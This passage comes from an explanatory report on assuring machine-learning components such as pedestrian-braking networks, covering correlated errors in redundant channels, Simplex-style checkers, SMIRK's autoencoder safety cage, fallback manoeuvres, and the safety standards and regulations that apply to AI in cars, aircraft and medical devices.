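| 0.1 | A tenth of misses share a cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.25 | Networks with different views | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.58 | Networks with separate training data | 1 in 1,700 |
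| 0.71 | Networks with the same training data | 1 in 1,400 |

The measured correlations come from weak networks that got roughly 9% to 34% of images wrong, so they may not hold for a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000. A developer still can't simply assume a lower correlation. If the channels were independent, fewer than 4,000 failure-free tests of each would support a joint miss rate of one in a million, compared with 3 million tests of the whole system. But Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system, so testing the channels separately has little advantage.

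### Hard images defeat most networks

Some images are hard for almost every network. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of an image classifier with an average accuracy of 69%. If their errors had been independent and all images equally difficult, all 13 would have been wrong on about one image in 4 million, but they were all wrong on 14.3% of the 50,000 test images. On the images that only some of the networks got right, some pairs of networks made nearly independent errors. A second network is therefore most useful on images of medium difficulty.

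Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran a similar test in a driving simulator. One detector made an error on 19% of objects, counting both missed objects and false boxes. Five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 4.4%. If their errors had been independent and each had the first detector's error rate, all five would have been wrong on 0.03%. When the same detector was run on images from five cameras, mounted up to 1.2 metres apart, it was wrong on 9.7% of objects in every image. Detectors of similar design shared more errors. Two from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for an unrelated pair.

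The 4.4% is also a best case, because it assumes the system always picks the correct detector when the detectors disagree, whereas in practice it has to take a vote. The best vote among four detectors had a mean average precision of 60.9 out of 100, barely above the 58.8 of the best single detector, and adding a fifth detector lowered the score.

Redundant versions of conventional software can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although later work found that several versions can still be more reliable than one. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults present in every copy are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems at nuclear plants,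 where the established defence is to use different designs.

Different kinds of sensor can help more, because sun that blinds a camera doesn't blind a radar. But they can still share weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that if the software merges all the sensors into a single picture of the road, they are no longer independent channels, even though their fields of view overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to frozen frames, delays and calibration errors, which can introduce errors into the combined picture while every sensor appears healthy. For example, a camera misaligned by one degree misplaces a person 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres.

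### Brake if either detects a person, or only if both do?

The benefit of a second channel also depends on how the system combines the two. If the car brakes when either channel detects a person, it misses fewer people but brakes for every false detection by either. If it brakes only when both detect a person, ghost braking becomes rarer, but the car fails to brake for about 2 people in 1,000 instead of 1. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a vote between two networks that returns "undecided" when they disagree. The designers then have to choose what the car does in that case.

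SMIRK brakes the car only if the radar detects an object and the network then finds a pedestrian. Requiring both detections protects against ghost braking, but a failure of either one is enough for the car to miss a person.

### A simple checker that can overrule the network

In a doer/checker design, a complex component does the work and a simpler one can overrule it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

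Suppose a network controls a car's speed, and a checker uses radar to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. The car needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. At 70 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, this is 29 metres. When the measured distance falls to that value, the checker takes control away from the network and brakes. Engineers can prove that this rule stops the car in time for a stationary obstacle without knowing anything about the network, but only if their assumptions hold. On ice, with a deceleration of 2, the car needs 100 metres, and the checker would act far too late.

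Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *GURU* cites its use in flight control and spacecraft autonomy, and proposes a larger version in which a rules engine determines whether a learned component or a verified program, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, controls the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such designs because testing before deployment can't cover every situation a learned component will encounter.

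A checker needs inputs that don't depend on the component it checks. If the checker in the car took its distances from the network's bounding boxes and the network detected nothing, the check would pass even with an obstacle ahead. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and explains that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, so the backup should use a different algorithm or sensor.

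The same concern applies to language models that check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. A hospital that used a second model to approve the first one's medication orders would probably let some shared mistakes through. A fixed dose limit would still block any order above the limit, even if both models misread the same note.

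A checker that intervenes too often can also be dangerous, or so annoying that people switch it off. One remedy is to intervene earlier and more gently. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a simulated "safety shield" that, in one example, avoided a collision with less braking than a standard emergency brake. When the two systems ran together and both triggered, the emergency brake had priority.

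### SMIRK's safety cage

SMIRK has a published checker, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on SMIRK's training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

When the pedestrian network finds a person, the software cuts out that part of the image and passes it to the autoencoder, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds it. If the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004, the software rejects the detection. Simple rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly, provide another check. The car brakes only if the detection passes.

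Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on images of a woman, a child, a construction worker and two geometric shapes. None of these figures or shapes had appeared in the training data.

| Error rate | Permitted | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False boxes per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

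The autoencoder cut the number of false boxes from 330 to 23, and without it SMIRK would have exceeded its own limit. But it also increased misses from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The autoencoder is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, and it probably rejected him because his work clothes looked unlike anything worn by the three adults in the training images.

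Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later frames, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for a person altogether. SMIRK also switches the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 metres away, where it was unreliable.

In the simulator, the complete SMIRK system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. The system never braked for a geometric shape. These results are encouraging for a demonstrator, but braking in all 25 scenarios is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%.

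The safety cage reduces ghost braking but makes SMIRK miss more pedestrians. That makes sense if an attentive driver can brake for the people it misses, but it could be deadly in a car without a driver. The cage can't reduce misses, because it examines the same camera image as the network and runs only after the network has detected someone. To protect against misses, a designer could let the radar trigger the brakes by itself when a collision is 1.5 seconds away. At 70 km/h that leaves 29 metres, just enough to stop on a dry road. Braking on radar alone would cause more ghost braking, though, since a large metal plate on the road can cause a false radar detection.

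### Slowing down while the system is unsure

A car can take precautions short of full braking when its vision software can't identify an object. If the object is 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that the car slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognisable. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should leave plenty of room around it.

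Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h is 100 metres from an unidentified object and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. After 77 metres it has slowed to 30 km/h, and can stop in less than 5 of the remaining 23 metres if it brakes hard. The slower approach also gives the network about 1.6 extra seconds, or 16 more frames, to identify the object. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the passengers have lost a few seconds, and a driver behind has had time to react.

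This works only if the software detects its own uncertainty. If an object detector misses an obstacle and returns an empty list of bounding boxes, the car has no reason to slow down. A monitor that raises many false alarms would make the car drive too slowly. The car also needs a rule for what to do if it stays uncertain. The Waymo car that met a flooded lane slowed down as it should have, but then drove on into the water.

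### When stopping is dangerous

If a system can't continue safely, it may attempt a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach the safest state it still can. For a car this often means stopping, but a stationary car on a freeway is also a hazard. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 113 metres to stop. If the stopped car comes into view around a bend only 80 metres ahead, that driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. Pulling over avoids this, but the Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a woman underneath it shows that no single manoeuvre suits every emergency. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

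The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the normal function. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that steering cannot keep on course because the road is slippery. The fail-safe response is to brake, but the road is also too slippery for the brakes to slow the car in time.

A degraded mode lets the system continue with fewer functions or tighter limits, for example by driving slowly on radar alone after the camera fails. Developers have to train and test this mode like any other. The Zoox model described earlier did better with no camera images than with delayed ones because its training had included examples with missing images.

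### Handing over to a person

A system can hand control to the driver, who is a very capable backup but may not be paying attention. Suppose the pedestrian brake detects its own failure when a person is 78 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. At 70 km/h, the car needs 24 metres to stop under hard braking. That leaves 54 metres, or 2.8 seconds, for the driver to notice the warning, look up, understand the situation and press the pedal. This may be enough for a driver who is already watching the road, but one who is reading a message has to do much more in the same time.

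People had even less time in the real crashes described earlier. Uber's software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Tesla's monitor warned drivers late or not at all. A late warning may still prompt the driver to brake, but a safety analysis can't assume that it will.

Handing control to the driver is much more suitable when the system can predict its own limits. If a car designed only for freeways is travelling at 110 km/h and the map shows that the freeway ends in two kilometres, it can alert the driver 65 seconds ahead. It still needs a safe place to stop before the freeway ends, in case the driver is asleep.

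## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Even a system with good backups has some chance of failing to brake for a person, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is enough. Laws bind manufacturers, but standards, which are technical documents written jointly by experts from industry and elsewhere, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Most documents written specifically for learned components are voluntary or still drafts.

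### Why the older standards fit poorly

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, assume that engineers can start from hazards and derive what the code must do. ISO 26262 gives each hazard a level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The team then writes requirements, traces each piece of code to a requirement and tests more strictly at higher levels.

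This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can trace one of SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters to a requirement. Standard measures of testing, such as statement coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests have run), also become meaningless. A network performs the same operations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph of an empty road can give 100% coverage, although nobody has tested whether the network can detect a person.

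ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. According to the report, a learned model can still be transparent and complete enough to meet functional-safety requirements if a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its output. A model that predicts brake temperature from speed and pedal pressure might qualify, but a pedestrian detector would not, because no scientific law connects pixel values to people.

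### Standards for failures without a fault

Under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on functional insufficiency, engineers look for conditions, such as low sun, that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risk from each. They also use road tests and simulation to search for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria the manufacturer sets itself.

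ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both car standards to AI, applying ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. It also covers some components outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. The team responsible for the whole vehicle still does the hazard analysis. ISO already lists the document for revision, and a full series of standards is to follow. The series' general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, became an official project only in October 2026.

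TR 5469 gives information rather than requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. According to the proposal for TS 22440, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the general functional-safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. TS 22440 is still a draft, and the comment period for one part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

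### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

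Even then, the Act's requirements will not apply directly to a car's pedestrian brake. The Act puts cars and aircraft in Section B of its Annex I, and only a few of its articles apply to products listed there. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those products. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B as well and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

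A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. If retraining counts as a significant change, this exemption could discourage a company from correcting an eye-screening network that does badly with a new camera.

### Aviation and medicine

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and they were still a proposal in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

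The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been working since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft systems. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

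US rules require a manufacturer to submit a new application if a change to a cleared medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model may be such a change. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a device together with a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Non-binding FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks.

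For example, a company might plan to retrain its eye-screening network on images from a new camera. The plan could allow release only if the new version detects at least 90% of severe cases with both the old and new cameras. The FDA can then judge that threshold before anyone knows the result. The plan would not let the company add a different disease, because that would change the device's intended use.

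| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary, due for revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US rules on changing medical devices | Binding, with non-binding guidance on change plans |

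### Data quality

The AI Act requires the training and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask how developers selected, labelled and protected their data. ISO/PAS 8800 is more detailed and divides work on a dataset into stages, from safety analysis to maintenance. For the pedestrian brake, the safety analysis might show that annotators often overlook people in dark coats. The team could then require a second annotator for every image with poor contrast.

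These demands mainly concern the data used to build and test a model. The older standards cover some faults in the live data pipeline well. ISO 26262 lists lost, delayed and repeated messages among the communication faults to consider, so a team that follows it has good reason to check for frozen camera frames. It is less helpful for training-serving skew, because every message arrives correctly.

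### Performance across the operating domain

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The manufacturer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

A declared average could hide a serious weakness, such as the high miss rate at night of the detector described earlier. Article 15 does not require separate figures for day and night, but another article requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy.

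EASA is more specific about operating conditions, requiring developers to declare the system's operational domain and provide evidence that it works safely and reliably there. It also suggests checking whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The National Academies recommend going further, dividing the domain into scenarios and setting lower error rates for those where a mistake would do more harm. For example, an automatic brake might need a lower miss rate for a child near a school than for an adult far ahead on an open road.

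### Input checks and monitoring

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings and, where appropriate, to be protected against adversarial examples. It mentions redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one optional way to achieve resilience. TR 5469 describes more specific designs, including a supervisor that keeps a system within safe limits, similar to the doer/checker designs in the last section.

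After release, the emphasis shifts to detecting and responding to problems. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting data from vehicles in use, reassessing the risk, and retraining and re-approving the model. It also calls for periodic review of the argument that the system is safe. EASA suggests asking how an operator will detect data drift and falling performance. It warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs training, timely alerts and a workable way to take over.

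The AI Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. But the rule applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, so it may not cover a hospital model that stays fixed for a year and is then retrained on records its own warnings have changed.

### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires one. Each claim in the argument needs evidence and reasoning that shows how the evidence supports it.

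Suppose the team claims that, on rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, the pedestrian brake fails to brake in time for at most 1 in 1,000 people in the car's path. The table shows a possible argument for this claim.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The data cover the people and conditions in the claim | Numbers of images by clothing, posture and distance; a second check of the labels |
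| The brake meets the limit | 3,000 independent approaches without a failure |
| The system notices faulty frames | Tests with frozen, late and overexposed frames |
| The system recognises conditions outside the claim | Tests at dusk and in rain |
| The claim stays true after release | Reports of missed people; new tests after each update |

By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without a failure support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But a reviewer might notice that only 30 of those approaches involved people in work clothes. For that group, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The team could run more tests or add a radar channel. It could also exclude road workers from the claim, but it would then need another way to protect them.

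As the example shows, the method's main strength is that a reviewer can challenge a particular step. Its weakness is that the people who want to sell the system usually choose the evidence. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. They also propose having several teams write requirements independently, since good agreement between them suggests that the requirements are valid.

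### Should a standard set the threshold?

Critics complain that these documents name desirable properties without specifying how much of each is enough. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act does not clearly define those three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in Article 15. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a similar gap because, ISO explains, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. A manufacturer could therefore follow the whole process and still choose a weak safety target.

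The usual reply is that the threshold must depend on each system's hazards. Suppose a car may fail to brake for at most 1 in 10,000 people in its path. If an attentive driver independently catches nine out of ten of the automatic brake's failures, the brake can miss 1 in 1,000 people. In a driverless car, it can miss only 1 in 10,000, and the team needs 30,000 failure-free tests to show this instead of 3,000. A single limit for all pedestrian detectors would be too loose for one car or needlessly strict for the other. According to the National Academies, a component's accuracy target also depends on the cost of collecting data and of handling the component's errors elsewhere in the system.

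Meeting a single overall limit can also give false reassurance. With its safety cage, SMIRK stayed within its limit for missed pedestrians, although most of the misses were images of one construction worker. A useful threshold would have to apply to each important group and condition as well as to the average.

This reply is convincing for components but not for the system as a whole. The example's figure of 1 in 10,000 still needs a basis. In aviation, regulators limit how often a system may fail according to how severe the consequences would be, and engineers work out from those limits what each part must achieve. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, instead limits the speed at which a car may still hit a pedestrian dummy in each track test. A few staged tests can't show how often the braking system fails on the road.

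For failures outside those tests, ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, so the critics have a strong case there. Work on a related ISO report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. Shared metrics would make it easier to compare two manufacturers' brakes, but someone would still have to decide how many missed people are acceptable.
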